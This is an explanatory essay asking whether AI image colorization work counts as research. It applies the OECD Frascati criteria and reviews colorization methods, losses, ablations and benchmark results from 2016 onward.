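# Is applied AI art or image colorization genuine research? Novelty, benchmarks and the recombination of known components

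## What is in dispute, and what makes work research?

Image colorization produces a plausible color version of a grayscale image. Researchers have worked on automatic methods since the early 2000s. Most current methods use neural networks, which learn from large collections of color photographs what colors grass, skin and sky usually are. AI art consists of pictures and other artworks made with generative models, which are networks that produce new images after training on existing ones. Both are part of computer vision and generative machine learning. Critics object that people who publish on either topic are doing engineering or decoration, not research.

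The strongest form of the objection applies to far more than colorization. A group takes someone else's network and someone else's loss function (the formula that scores a network's errors during training), trains the combination on a standard dataset, adjusts it until it beats the previous best result by half a point, and publishes. Nobody learns why the score improved. A few months later another group does the same with a different combination, and the earlier paper has no further use. When the output is a colorized photograph, critics add that the task hardly mattered to begin with.

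In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gives a current academic version of the complaint, criticizing "benchmark-driven engineering", in which people scale up models, adjust training recipes and modify architectures, then offer a higher score as evidence. Diaz-Rodriguez argues that several simultaneous changes can push a score in opposite directions, so nobody can attribute the gain, and that negative results and results that would reveal a mechanism go underreported. Yet the paper's own examples of this style include AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, and ResNet, a network design that later systems have reused constantly. Diaz-Rodriguez also grants that such work shows where and how well a method performs. The objection therefore needs a narrower target than benchmark-driven engineering as a whole.

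Critics and defenders tend to conflate three questions. Is a piece of work research at all, as opposed to routine use or engineering? Does it add knowledge that others can use? Does it merit a place in a selective conference or journal?

The answers can differ, as the colorization program DeOldify shows. Jason Antic built it with support from the start-up Fast.ai, largely from known parts. The network is a U-Net, a standard design for dividing an image into regions, and its first half is a ResNet already trained to recognize objects. The loss comes from earlier work on style transfer and compares images using features from another pretrained network. The training photographs come from ImageNet, a standard dataset. Antic released code and a blog post but no paper. Salmona, Bouza and Delon (2022) then wrote out the method mathematically in *DeOldify*, rebuilt it and tested its parts.

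They found that a whole phase of the training was unnecessary. In that phase, which Antic called "NoGAN", the colorizer trains against a second network that tries to tell colorized photographs from real ones. Salmona and colleagues got comparable pictures by skipping it and pushing each pixel away from gray with one line of arithmetic:

output = (1 − α) × gray + α × color, with α around 2.

They also found that the code for another phase, meant to keep colors steady between video frames, lacked the term that was supposed to do this. The phase made the colors duller and the video no steadier. These findings are weaker than they might be because they rest on looking at example images, without measured scores, but anyone who builds a colorizer can use them.

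The study by Salmona and colleagues was research because they did not know beforehand which parts of DeOldify mattered, and it added knowledge, although they did not set out to invent a method. *Image Processing On Line*, a journal that publishes algorithms together with their code, accepted it a little over three months after submission. A conference that selects for new methods might well have declined it, but that would not have meant it wasn't research. They judged DeOldify's pictures strikingly better than those of a well-known academic method, but much of the knowledge of how it worked stayed in the code until they extracted it. Antic had no paper to submit, so he never put DeOldify before a conference.

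The biologist Cohen argues in *Point of View* that funders and editors reward "novelty", although the word can now cover anything from showing a well-established phenomenon in a new system to testing a hypothesis without precedent. A venue's rejection of a paper for lack of novelty may therefore be weak evidence of whether the work was good science.

### How the field publishes

Computer vision researchers usually post a paper on the public server arXiv as a preprint, a version that no reviewer has yet approved, and also submit it to a conference. Conferences in this field carry more prestige than most journals. The best known is the annual Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, or CVPR. Its review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. For the 2026 conference, reviewers received their papers on December 15 and had until January 12 to report,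 with a suggested four to six hours for each paper. Authors then had a week to reply. Reviewers make recommendations, but senior researchers called area chairs and program chairs decide which papers to accept.

Since anyone can read the preprint, the conference no longer serves mainly to distribute the work. According to Goree (2022), reviewers once chose which papers fitted a limited budget, but now they measure what research is worth. One researcher Goree quotes calls them "the biggest benchmark by which you are evaluated". Careers depend on that measurement, which helps to explain why a dispute about a conference place so easily becomes a dispute about whether the work is research.

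The standard paper presents a method, compares it with others in a table of numbers, and reports which parts of the method made a difference. This form is fairly recent. For *Attention is All They Need* (2022), Goree, Appleby and colleagues interviewed twelve veteran researchers and counted the figures and tables in CVPR papers from 2013 to 2021. They report that most vision papers of the 1980s and 1990s argued from the geometry of the camera and contained no quantitative results. One interviewee doubted that a paper she published in 2003 had included a comparison with any competing method. The share of CVPR papers with at least one table rose from 75% in 2013 to 95% in 2021, and the average number of tables per paper rose from two to four, though not all of these tables compare results. Goree and colleagues connect the change with neural networks, which have too few theoretical guarantees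 for an author to argue from mathematics alone.

There was also a good practical reason for quantitative evaluation. Hertzmann (2020) recalls in *Quantitative Evaluation Isn't Everything* that researchers used to show results on their own data or on the same few images, and once enough methods competed, nobody could tell which ones were advances. Hertzmann still thinks that vision reviewers have become too attached to the numbers.

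A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and a fixed metric, on which researchers compare methods. A colorization benchmark might consist of ten thousand color photographs converted to gray, the task of restoring their color, and a formula for scoring the results. A baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one against. The state of the art, or SOTA, is the best result reported so far on a given benchmark. Oh (2026), in *Position*, finds that the phrase appears in a large share of abstracts at major venues, often more than 30%, and points out that a better mean score across several tasks shows only that a model ranks first on average.

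An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component to see what it contributes. Salmona and colleagues ran several on DeOldify. When they trained the network on plain pixel differences, without the borrowed feature comparison, the overall colors stayed roughly the same but the pictures had more blotches and uncolored patches. The feature comparison thus seems to help the network separate objects, while the pixel differences supply most of the color. Replacing absolute differences with squared ones did not visibly change the quality. Neither finding would have appeared in a results table showing only that DeOldify works.

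### The Frascati criteria

Governments have long needed a working definition of research because they measure national spending on it and often give tax relief for it. The standard reference is the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the latest edition of a guide that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has maintained for more than half a century. It defines research and experimental development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", including work to devise new applications of existing knowledge. The manual warns that its definitions are meant for statistical measurement, so they cannot settle a philosophical argument. They do provide a test that was not designed to favor or discredit computer vision.

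The definition covers three kinds of activity. Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind. Applied research is original investigation that also seeks new knowledge but aims at a specific practical objective. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more of it, to make or improve products and processes. One of the OECD's examples of applied research is a study of how spammers operate and what motivates them, done to reduce spam. "Applied" therefore describes a kind of research, and a colorization project done for an archive can qualify, provided someone involved is trying to find something out.

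A project must meet five criteria together, at least in principle:

- Novel: the project aims at new findings. A company need only look for something new to its industry, while the OECD expects universities to pursue entirely new advances in knowledge. Copying, imitation and reverse engineering do not count.
- Creative: it rests on original, non-obvious concepts or hypotheses. This rules out routine changes to products, though a new method for a common task can qualify.
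- Uncertain: at the outset nobody can fix precisely what the outcome will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the researchers plan and budget the work and keep records of the process and the result.
- Transferable or reproducible: others can take over the knowledge and reproduce the result. Knowledge that stays in the researchers' heads fails this test, and a recorded negative result passes it.

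The criteria do not include the size or importance of the result, so a gain of half a point neither qualifies nor disqualifies a project. Copying does not count as novel, but a project to reproduce an existing result can be novel if it reveals discrepancies. This exception closely fits the DeOldify study.

Under the OECD manual, a software project counts as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to systematically resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Using software for a new purpose is not in itself an advance. Routine debugging and building applications with known methods and existing tools do not count. Customizing a product for a particular use counts only if it adds knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program. But the manual describes advances in software as generally incremental, so a small step can qualify.

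### Three test cases

Three colorization projects show how the criteria work. In the first, someone runs an existing model on a family album. In the second, someone fine-tunes that model for an archive, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of images. In the third, a researcher designs a new loss because the old one fails for a reason the researcher can state.

| Criterion | Family album | Archive | New loss |
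|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | No. The pictures are new, but they contain no new finding. | Only if the staff look for something that the field does not know. | Yes, unless somebody has already published the remedy. |
| Creative | No. This is ordinary use of a tool. | Usually not. The procedure is standard. | Yes. The formula follows from a diagnosis. |
| Uncertain | Only about which colors look right. | Somewhat, though often only about how much tuning it will take. | Yes. The new loss may not cure the fault, or may cause another. |
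| Systematic | Rarely. | Possible, with a plan and records. | Possible, with a plan and records. |
| Transferable | The family can share pictures but no knowledge. | Only if the staff record what they learned. | Yes, through the formula, the code and the tests. |
| R&D? | No | Usually not | Yes |

Colorizing a photo album with the rebuilt DeOldify is clearly not research, whether the album belongs to a family or a museum. The user chooses two settings, the resolution at which the network works and the strength of the colors, and Salmona and colleagues recommend ranges for both. Trying a few values until a grandmother's face looks natural takes some judgment, but it teaches nobody anything new about colorization.

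Whether the archive's project is research depends on what the staff set out to learn. Suppose the collection consists of portraits on an old photographic emulsion that barely registered red, so lips and red cloth came out almost black. The model was trained on gray versions of modern color photographs, in which red appears lighter. If the staff continue the training on a few thousand suitable images until the curators are satisfied, they have customized a product. If they test whether the dark reds cause the errors, they are doing research. They could imitate the old emulsion in one set of training images, leave a second set unchanged, compare the two resulting models on the same portraits, and write up the outcome even if the models performed alike. Both projects would use the same network and roughly the same amount of computing.

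The new loss needs a little arithmetic. Suppose that half the cars in the training photographs are red, at +60 on a scale that runs from green to red, and half are green, at −60. In the gray version they look alike, and the network must settle on a single value *c*. Under a loss that squares the error, the expected loss is

½(*c* − 60)² + ½(*c* + 60)² = *c*² + 3600.

This is smallest at *c* = 0, which is gray. The network makes cars dull because it is trained to minimize this formula, so more training will not help.

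Anyone who has worked this out can also predict what a better loss would do. If the network instead gives a probability to each of many possible colors, red and green can both keep a high probability and the program can pick one. Cars should then come out colorful, while grass, which is usually green, should hardly change. Diaz-Rodriguez calls such an observable pattern a "signature" and wants researchers to design experiments to detect it instead of aiming for a place in a ranking. The new loss could still fail, for example by producing cars with patches of both colors. Colorization researchers made this change in the 2010s, so a newcomer who proposed it today would fail the test of novelty and would need to diagnose another fault.

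The archive and the new loss might each raise a benchmark score by half a point. A reader could not tell from the score alone which project's researchers were trying to answer a question.

### Where the criteria leave room for dispute

The criteria are least decisive on obviousness, which determines whether recombining known components counts as research. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, reproduces the British tax authority's advice on this point. Under that advice, combining standard technologies can be R&D if a competent professional could not readily deduce how the separate components should fit together to work as intended. The claimant must show that routine methods of assembly would have failed, and the complexity of the whole system is not enough. Competent professionals could disagree about whether DeOldify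 passes this test, because each main part had a published use close to the one Antic gave it, yet the assembled program outperformed an established academic method.

Uncertainty causes a different problem. Nobody can predict the exact score of a training run, so if that were enough, every run would be research. Under the OECD draft, building a model's architecture and choosing its performance measures is in most cases experimental development at best, even if practitioners call it "research". The exception is a separate project that studies the model's features for their own sake. Australian tax guidance, as summarized in the same draft, is less strict. In its example, a fictional company trains models on different selections of satellite and weather data to predict soil moisture. The company may treat these experiments as core R&D because experts could not have known in advance which combination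 of variables would work.

A group that tries combinations of known components until one scores higher is in much the same position as the Australian company, provided that it keeps records and tests a hypothesis. Under the stricter reading, its work would often count as experimental development rather than research in the narrow sense, which partly supports the critics. But experimental development is part of R&D, so work that meets the five criteria still fits the definition of R&D under either label.

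Research is hard to separate from other work in practice, even for organizations with strong incentives to do so. Amazon declines to report R&D separately in its accounts to the US financial regulator because, it says, any dividing line would be imprecise. The OECD warned in draft guidance that automation can make the steps of a machine learning project routine, and so call into question whether they still count as R&D. It has since issued the guidance as a complement to the manual. Fine-tuning a colorizer on old portraits may once have required someone to work out how to do it. When a standard tool can do the same job, an archive needs a different research question.

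## What has image colorization research found out?

In 2016 three groups published neural networks that colorize photographs. Two of them had dropped the usual loss because they could explain why it made pictures gray. Their papers and later ones can be used to check whether colorization research produces knowledge as well as pictures.

### The missing color channels

Most of these programs work in a color space called Lab, which describes each pixel by three numbers. L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. Distances in this space roughly match how different two colors look to people. A grayscale photograph supplies L, and the program has to predict a and b for every pixel.

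Any color photograph can serve as training data. The network receives the photograph's lightness (L) channel and learns to predict its color (a and b) channels. The original image is the ground truth, but it is only one of many acceptable answers. Grass is usually green, but an apple may be red, green or yellow, and a gray picture seldom reveals the color of a shirt. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) therefore aimed for colors that could fool a viewer and did not try to recover the real ones.

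Lightness alone reveals little about color. Zhang and colleagues gave their trained network a gray version of a standard color chart, and it failed to recover the colors even though the patches differ considerably in lightness. Yet it gave different colors to two vegetables that were almost equally light. The demonstration used only a handful of images, but it suggests that the network depends on recognizing what is in the picture.

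Colorization is difficult when recognizing an object leaves several colors possible. As with the red and green cars, squared error is then smallest for gray. Suppose an object is equally often (30, 0), a muted red, and (−30, 0), a muted green. Gray, at (0, 0), always has a squared error of 30² = 900. A guess of red is exactly right half the time and 60 units off the other half, so its squared error averages ½ × 60² = 1,800, and the same is true of green. In general, expected squared error is smallest at the average of the possible colors, and the average of several vivid colors is a dull one. Absolute error has a similar problem. As *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) explains, it is smallest at the median, which is often grayish too. In this example, every point between the red and the green has the same expected absolute error, 30, so minimizing it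 doesn't favor a real color over gray.

### How Zhang, Isola and Efros avoided gray

Most earlier programs needed a person to scribble colors onto parts of the picture or supply a similar color photograph to copy from. The first neural networks that worked without this help were trained to predict one color per pixel by minimizing squared error, and their results looked washed out. Zhang and colleagues changed what the network predicts, how the loss counts errors, and how the program turns a prediction into a color.

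"Colorful Image Colorization" divides the plane formed by the a and b color channels into squares of 10 by 10 units and keeps the 313 squares, or bins, that correspond to displayable colors. For each pixel, the network gives a probability to each bin. This makes colorization a classification problem, like deciding which of a thousand objects a photograph shows.

The loss is cross-entropy, which for one pixel is

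loss = −Σ *z* log *ẑ*,

where *ẑ* is the probability that the network gives to a bin, *z* is the true answer, and the sum runs over all bins. If the true color falls in a single bin, the loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that bin. For the red and green object, a network that gives each color a probability of ½ has a loss of about 0.69 every time. One that puts 98% on gray and 1% on each true color has a loss of about 4.6. Gray is no longer the safe guess. In practice Zhang and colleagues spread the true answer over the five nearest bins, so that the network could learn more quickly which colors are neighbors.

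This leaves another source of dullness. Photographs contain a great deal of cloud, pavement, dirt and wall, and dull pixels outnumber vivid ones by orders of magnitude. A network can reach a low total loss while doing badly on the vivid ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied each pixel's loss by a weight that depends on how rare its color is:

*w* ∝ 1 / ((1 − λ) *p* + λ/*Q*).

Here *p* is the smoothed share of training pixels in that color bin, *Q* is 313, and λ is ½. They scaled the weights to average 1 over the training pixels. The term λ/*Q* keeps the weights from becoming extreme. If one color makes up 10% of all pixels and another 0.01%, the formula counts the rare color about 31 times as heavily as the common one, whereas weights in strict inverse proportion would count it 1,000 times as heavily.

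The program still has to choose one color per pixel. Averaging the predicted distribution makes the colors dull again, with a sepia tone. Choosing the most probable bin gives vivid colors but also blotches, such as red patches on a bus. Zhang and colleagues compromised with a method they call the annealed mean. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, rescale the results to add up to 1, and then take the average. At a temperature *T* of 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as *T* approaches 0 it becomes the most probable color. They chose 0.38. If the network gives red (30, 0) a probability of 0.6 and green (−30, 0) a probability of 0.4, the ordinary mean has an *a* value of 6, which is almost gray. At 0.38 the probabilities become about 0.74 and 0.26, and the *a* value rises to about 15. An exact tie between these two colors would still come out gray at any temperature above zero, so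 this step helps only where the network already gives one color a higher probability.

### The human test

To test whether people found the colors believable, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 participants per method through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial, participants saw an original photograph and a recolored version for one second each, then clicked on the one they thought had computer-generated colors. They received feedback on ten practice pairs but not on the 40 test pairs. Each session covered a single method, and all sessions went online at the same time so that the groups would be comparable. In a tenth of the trials, the recolored version had the colors of an unrelated photograph. Participants spotted 87% of these fakes, so most participants were paying attention.

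If a method reproduced the original colors exactly, participants could only guess and would pick the wrong picture half the time, so the method should score 50%. Some individual pictures scored higher, in many cases because the original photograph had poor white balance and the network gave it more typical colors.

| Version of the network | Trials in which it fooled people (± standard error) |
|---|---|
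| Squared error | 21.2% ± 2.5 |
| Squared error, starting from the finished full version | 23.9% ± 2.8 |
| Classification | 25.2% ± 2.7 |
| Classification with reweighting (full version) | 32.3% ± 2.2 |

All four versions share a network design and a training set of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, so the table is an ablation of the loss. The full version significantly outperformed each of the others (p < 0.05), although on plain pixel accuracy it scored about the same as painting everything gray. Switching from squared error to classification gained only 4 points, little more than the standard error of either figure. Most of the improvement came with the reweighting. Zhang and colleagues did not try reweighting with squared error, so the experiment doesn't show whether reweighting works without the bins. They also compared temperatures only by eye.

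The squared-error version that started from the finished full network did nearly as well as plain classification and matched it on pixel accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that squared error can lead to accurate colors but is hard to train from scratch. Squared error does favor average colors, but that may only partly explain why earlier pictures were dull.

Nearly all the components were old. The network follows VGG, a well-known design for recognizing objects. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers, and giving rare classes extra weight is a common remedy for unbalanced data. The temperature comes from simulated annealing, an optimization technique published in 1983. The bins had a precedent too. Charpiat, Hofmann and Schölkopf classified colors in 2008 and pointed out that one object can have several plausible colors.

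Zhang and colleagues diagnosed a problem, proposed a remedy based on the diagnosis, and measured how well it worked. Their result is useful beyond colorizing old photographs, because many prediction tasks have more than one right answer. They also contributed the human test, which several later groups adopted.

### Was the idea in the air?

Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization*, presented a very similar method at the same meeting, the European Conference on Computer Vision. Their network also predicts a histogram over color bins for each pixel, and they too cite the 2008 paper for the technique. They started from a VGG network that could already recognize objects, and they combined information from all its layers at each pixel. They did not give rare colors extra weight.

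Larsson and colleagues also dealt with uncertainty in the opposite way. Where the predicted hues disagreed strongly, their program reduced the saturation, so doubtful areas became grayer. This "chromatic fading" cut the average error from 0.342 to 0.299, compared with 0.318 for a version trained on squared error. Without fading, two histogram versions that used bins along the a and b channels scored 0.321 and 0.328, slightly worse than squared error. This is unsurprising, since muted colors score better when error is measured as distance from the original.

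The methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Larsson and colleagues were roughly equal at fooling people in two human tests. In the test that Zhang and colleagues ran, Larsson and colleagues' method fooled people in 27.2% of trials. The full version of Zhang and colleagues' method did about 5 points better, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Guadarrama, Dahl and colleagues (2017) later ran a similar test in *PixColor*, with 500 images and five raters per image. There, Larsson and colleagues' method scored slightly higher, at 30.9% compared with 29.2%, each with a standard error of about 1 point.

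The third group, Iizuka, Simo-Serra and Ishikawa, kept squared error in *Let there be Color!* and argued instead that networks make mistakes because they process small regions without information about the kind of scene. Their network computes a 256-number summary of the whole image and joins it to the local features at every position. It is also trained to classify the type of scene, using 205 labels such as abbey or volcano. Without the summary, the network sometimes colored indoor ceilings like sky or the middle of a lake like ground. By combining the local features of one picture with the summary of another, the group could make a daytime scene look like dusk.

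Iizuka and colleagues asked ten people whether single pictures looked natural. The median share judged natural was 92.6% for the full network, 69.8% for one without the summary, and 97.7% for real photographs. These figures are far higher than 32.3% because participants did not see the original beside the picture, which made the question much easier. The reduced network also trained without the scene labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the summary. In the test by Guadarrama and colleagues, the method of Iizuka and colleagues fooled people in 25.8% of trials, fewer than either method that predicted histograms. However, it had trained on a different set of photographs, so its loss function may not fully explain the result.

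The idea of predicting many possible colors had been in print for eight years when two groups independently combined it with the same family of networks at the same time. Without Zhang and colleagues, the field would still have had neural color histograms in 2016, which reduces the novelty either group can claim. But the duplication makes the finding more credible, because two networks that differed in many details reached similar results. The conference accepted both papers.

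### Colorization as a pretext task

Both groups had another reason to care about colorization, which was its use as a pretext task. Researchers use pretext tasks, whose answers are already in the data, to make a network learn reusable features. A network more or less has to recognize a school bus to color it yellow. If colorization teaches this kind of recognition, people don't have to label millions of photographs by hand.

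The usual test is to train a network on colorization, keep its internal layers, and continue training on a small labeled dataset for another task. Zhang and colleagues did this with AlexNet and PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The tasks were to name the objects in a picture, locate them, and mark which pixels belong to them.

| Earlier training | Naming objects | Finding objects | Marking out pixels |
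|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 53.3% | 43.4% | 19.8% |
| Colorization | 65.6% | 46.9% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet labels | 79.9% | 56.8% | 48.0% |

Colorization closed about half the gap to human labels in naming objects and in marking which pixels belong to them, and about a quarter of the gap in finding objects. A network first trained to predict the relative position of two patches of a picture did better at finding objects, reaching 51.1%. Colorization's results on the other two tasks were the best at the time among methods that used no labels.

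The choice of loss can also noticeably change what a network learns about objects, even when it barely changes the accuracy of the colorized photographs. In *Colorization as a Proxy Task for Visual Understanding*, Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2017) trained one network with squared error and another with color histograms, then used both to mark out objects. The histogram network scored 52.9% and the squared-error network 48.0%. In the group's earlier paper, the same two approaches had produced pictures of almost equal measured accuracy. Larsson and colleagues suggest that this is because the program has to reduce each histogram to one color to make a picture, which partly restores the averaging. Someone who wants only the features can skip that step.

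They also found that the choice of network mattered more than researchers had noticed, since most groups had tested pretext tasks only on AlexNet. After colorization training, AlexNet scored 36.2% at marking out objects, VGG 50.7% and a deep ResNet 52.3%. With longer training and a wider view of the image, the ResNet reached 60.0%. A VGG network trained with labels still did clearly better, at 69.5%, despite being shallower than the ResNet.

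A colorization network's features are limited because its input contains no color. In *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) divided a network into two halves, one predicting color from lightness and the other lightness from color, so that together they cover the full image. They then froze the trained networks and tested how well a simple classifier could identify ImageNet objects from each one's features. At their best layers, the split network reached 35.4% accuracy, a network trained on colorization alone 33.1%, and one trained on labels 50.5%.

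Their ablations are more informative than the 2-point gain. A network that reproduced its whole input, both lightness and color, reached only 20.1%. Predicting lightness from color reached 23.9%. Two colorization networks side by side reached 32.2%, so having two halves does not alone explain the result. The features improved when the network had to predict something missing from its input, and withholding color worked much better than withholding lightness.

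Colorization looked less promising as a way to train networks when researchers tried it on a larger scale. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained networks on up to 100 million photographs, using either colorization or a jigsaw task in which the network works out how nine pieces of a picture were shuffled. More data helped both, but the jigsaw was consistently better. Making the jigsaw harder improved results by about 5 points with a ResNet, while making colorization harder changed them by only about 2 points. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a network benefits from learning which colors go with which kinds of object, but gains little from finer distinctions of shade. They concluded that neither task was hard enough to exploit so much data. Researchers have since turned to other ways of learning from unlabeled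 images, such as those used in *DINOv3* (2025).

### Tracking from colorized video

Vondrick, Shrivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Emerges by Colorizing Videos*, also used colorization to train a network to follow objects through video, without paying people to mark the objects in thousands of videos. They gave the network one frame in color and a later frame in gray, and let it color the gray frame only by copying from the color one. To copy the right color, the network has to find where each part of the scene was in the earlier frame.

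The network computes a list of numbers, *f*, for every pixel. For a pixel *j* in the gray frame and a pixel *i* in the color frame, it calculates a weight

*A*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*f*ᵢ · *f*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ · *f*ⱼ),

where *k* runs over all pixels of the color frame. The weights for each *j* add up to 1. The predicted color of *j* is the average of all the colors in the reference frame, using these weights. After training, Vondrick and colleagues replaced the colors with labels such as "dog" and "background" and left the weights alone. The same formula then carries the labels through the video.

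The researchers trained their model on 300,000 YouTube videos and tested it on DAVIS, a benchmark in which a program receives the outlines of objects in a video's first frame and has to find those objects in the rest. The scores measure how much the program's outlines overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Features from single-image colorization | 4.7 |
| Keep the outlines from the first frame | 22.1 |
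| Best optical flow method | 26.7 |
| Video colorization by copying | 34.6 |
| Training with human labels | 55.1 |

Optical flow methods, the natural competitors, estimate how each pixel moves between frames. Video colorization beat them without using any labels, but remained far behind methods trained with labels. Vondrick and colleagues also trained a network to colorize single images, using the loss from *Colorful Image Colorization*, and its features were much worse for tracking than assuming that nothing moves. The ability to track therefore came from having to copy colors from another frame, rather than from learning what color things usually have.

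The method relies on objects keeping their color, so it can fail when, for example, somebody switches on a green lamp. Vondrick and colleagues also found that tracking tended to fail where colorization failed, so better video colorization might improve tracking. Tracking has also helped colorization. *Reference-Based Video Colorization with Spatiotemporal Correspondence* (2020) describes a colorizer that tracks regions using its own matches between frames, without extra training, and so keeps their colors faithful to the reference.

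Newer trackers can work without colorization training. *Point Prompting* (2025) marks a point in a video with a colored dot and has a general video generator regenerate the video with the dot in it. The dot's position in each frame gives the track. A red dot is hard to find in a scene with red objects, so the method first tones down the reds in the video.

### Adversarial networks, transformers and diffusion

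After 2016, colorization researchers adopted each new type of image generator in turn. Some of this work revealed something about color, while other work mainly raised benchmark scores.

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* introduced the program pix2pix and brought in adversarial training, which pits the colorizer against a second network, as in DeOldify's "NoGAN" phase. The researchers hoped this second network would learn to reject gray. On street scenes, the colors moved closer to the range found in real photographs. A variant whose second network assessed each pixel separately did not make the pictures sharper, but it turned a gray bus red. Colorfulness and sharpness are therefore separate problems, and a very simple addition can help with colorfulness.

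On ImageNet photographs, pix2pix, a general tool, did less well than the specialized method of Zhang and colleagues. In a human test modeled on the 2016 design, pix2pix fooled people in 22.5% of trials and the specialized method in 27.8%. A squared-error network fooled people in 16.3% of trials, but its difference from pix2pix was not statistically significant. Pix2pix often still produced gray or faded pictures, even though its loss can in principle detect gray.

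The 2016 histogram methods all predict each pixel separately, so nothing forces two parts of one shirt to have the same color. To address this, Guadarrama and colleagues' *PixColor* borrows PixelCNN, a generator that works through an image one pixel at a time and takes the earlier pixels into account. This is slow, and a 256 by 256 picture has 65,536 pixels. Guadarrama and colleagues noticed that color varies much more gradually across a picture than lightness does. When they shrank the color channels of photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, enlarged them again and combined them with the sharp gray image, the results looked very close to the originals. PixelCNN therefore has to color only 784 pixels, and another network fits the colors to the edges in the gray picture.

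An ablation separates the choice of colors from their placement:

| Source of the small color image | Simple enlargement | Enlargement by a network |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | 19.9% | 33.9% |
| Original photograph | 29.6% | 43.6% |

The percentages again give the share of trials in which people took the result for the original. Even with the true colors, simply enlarging the 28-by-28 image left errors that people often noticed, so that image is not quite enough by itself. The network that fits colors to edges added 14 points in both rows, and using true colors instead of guessed ones added about 10. The table shows that in 2017 both the choice of colors and their exact placement still needed work. PixColor also came closer than the 2016 methods to the range of colors in real photographs, although it gave rare colors no extra weight.

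*Colorization Transformer* (Kumar, Weissenborn and Kalchbrenner, 2021) kept the plan of coloring a small image first but replaced the components with attention layers, which let every pixel use information from others. Full attention compares each pixel with every other, which takes about 16.8 million comparisons for an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The paper instead used axial attention, an existing technique that alternates between rows and columns and needs about 262,000 comparisons per pass. The first network assigns each pixel one of 512 coarse colors, and two more restore the finer shades and the full resolution.

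The gain in knowledge about color was modest. PixColor had needed a component already trained to recognize objects, and Kumar and colleagues got better scores without one, so a network can evidently learn enough about objects from the colorization task alone. Evaluators preferred the colorized picture to the original photograph in more than 60% of cases, which is impressive, but this was after people had chosen the best of three versions.

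Diffusion models then made much of the specialized machinery unnecessary. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Palette*, trained one by mixing noise into color photographs,

noisy picture = √γ × color picture + √(1 − γ) × noise,

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The network receives the gray photograph and the noisy picture and predicts the noise. Its loss is a squared error, yet the results are not gray. Each run begins with different noise, and once a car has started to turn red, that red is part of the input to the next step. The averaging takes place within small steps and no longer between finished cars.

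Palette colorizes pictures without color bins, weights for rare colors or a special color space. Saharia and colleagues used the same design and settings to fill in missing regions, extend pictures beyond their edges and repair compression damage. Palette's colorized pictures fooled people in 47.8% of trials, close to the 50% expected if the colors were perfect.

Their baseline used the same modern network but predicted colors directly with plain squared error, the loss blamed in the 2016 diagnosis. It fooled people in 39.45% of trials, against 36.55% for the Colorization Transformer and 29.9% for PixColor. A better architecture and large-scale training therefore more than made up for lacking the color-specific design of those two systems. The loss still mattered, since diffusion added more than 8 percentage points with an identical network. But most papers in this line of research changed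 the network and the treatment of color together, so their higher scores cannot show that they treat color better.

General models can now largely produce plausible color, so recent work has turned to other problems, including how to control which colors appear. Qiu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Palette based Color Guidance in Diffusion Models*, show that a text prompt can make the flowers in a picture lavender while the colors of everything else drift. Writing exact color values into the prompt did not reliably produce those colors. Giving the model a palette, chosen by the user or taken from another image, brought the result closer to the intended colors.

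Colorization can now be done by slightly adapting a general image editor. *Beyond Fixed Luminance* (2026) does this by training a small set of additional weights on 34,745 ImageNet pictures, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 1.3 million. Users can add the word "ortho" to the prompt to mark a photograph taken on a type of old film that darkens reds, and the model can then brighten those areas.

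## Does a better benchmark score mean better colorization?

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues measured their colorizers in four ways, and the results conflict. The version that fooled people most often had lower pixel accuracy than a network trained with squared error. Its pixel accuracy was barely higher than that of a program that leaves every picture gray. The three automatic scores below are based on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

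| Method | Pixel accuracy | Reweighted accuracy | Objects a classifier named correctly | Trials in which it fooled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors from an unrelated photograph | 84.2 | 57.3 | 41.0% | 13.0% |
| Everything gray | 89.1 | 58.0 | 52.7% | not tested |
| Dahl's earlier network | 90.4 | 58.9 | 48.7% | 18.3% |
| Squared error | 91.2 | 64.4 | 54.9% | 21.2% |
| Squared error, starting from the full version | 91.5 | 66.2 | 56.5% | 23.9% |
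| Classification | 91.6 | 65.1 | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Larsson and colleagues | 91.7 | 65.9 | 59.4% | 27.2% |
| Classification with reweighting (full version) | 89.5 | 67.3 | 56.0% | 32.3% |

To compute pixel accuracy, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each predicted color lay from the true one in the plane of the a and b channels. They counted the share of pixels within a given distance and averaged that share over all distances from 0 to 150. As long as no error exceeds 150, this amounts to

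accuracy = 100 × (1 − average error / 150).

A score of 89.1 means an average error of about 16 units, and 91.2 means about 13. Predicting gray for every pixel scores well because most of a typical photograph is already nearly gray.

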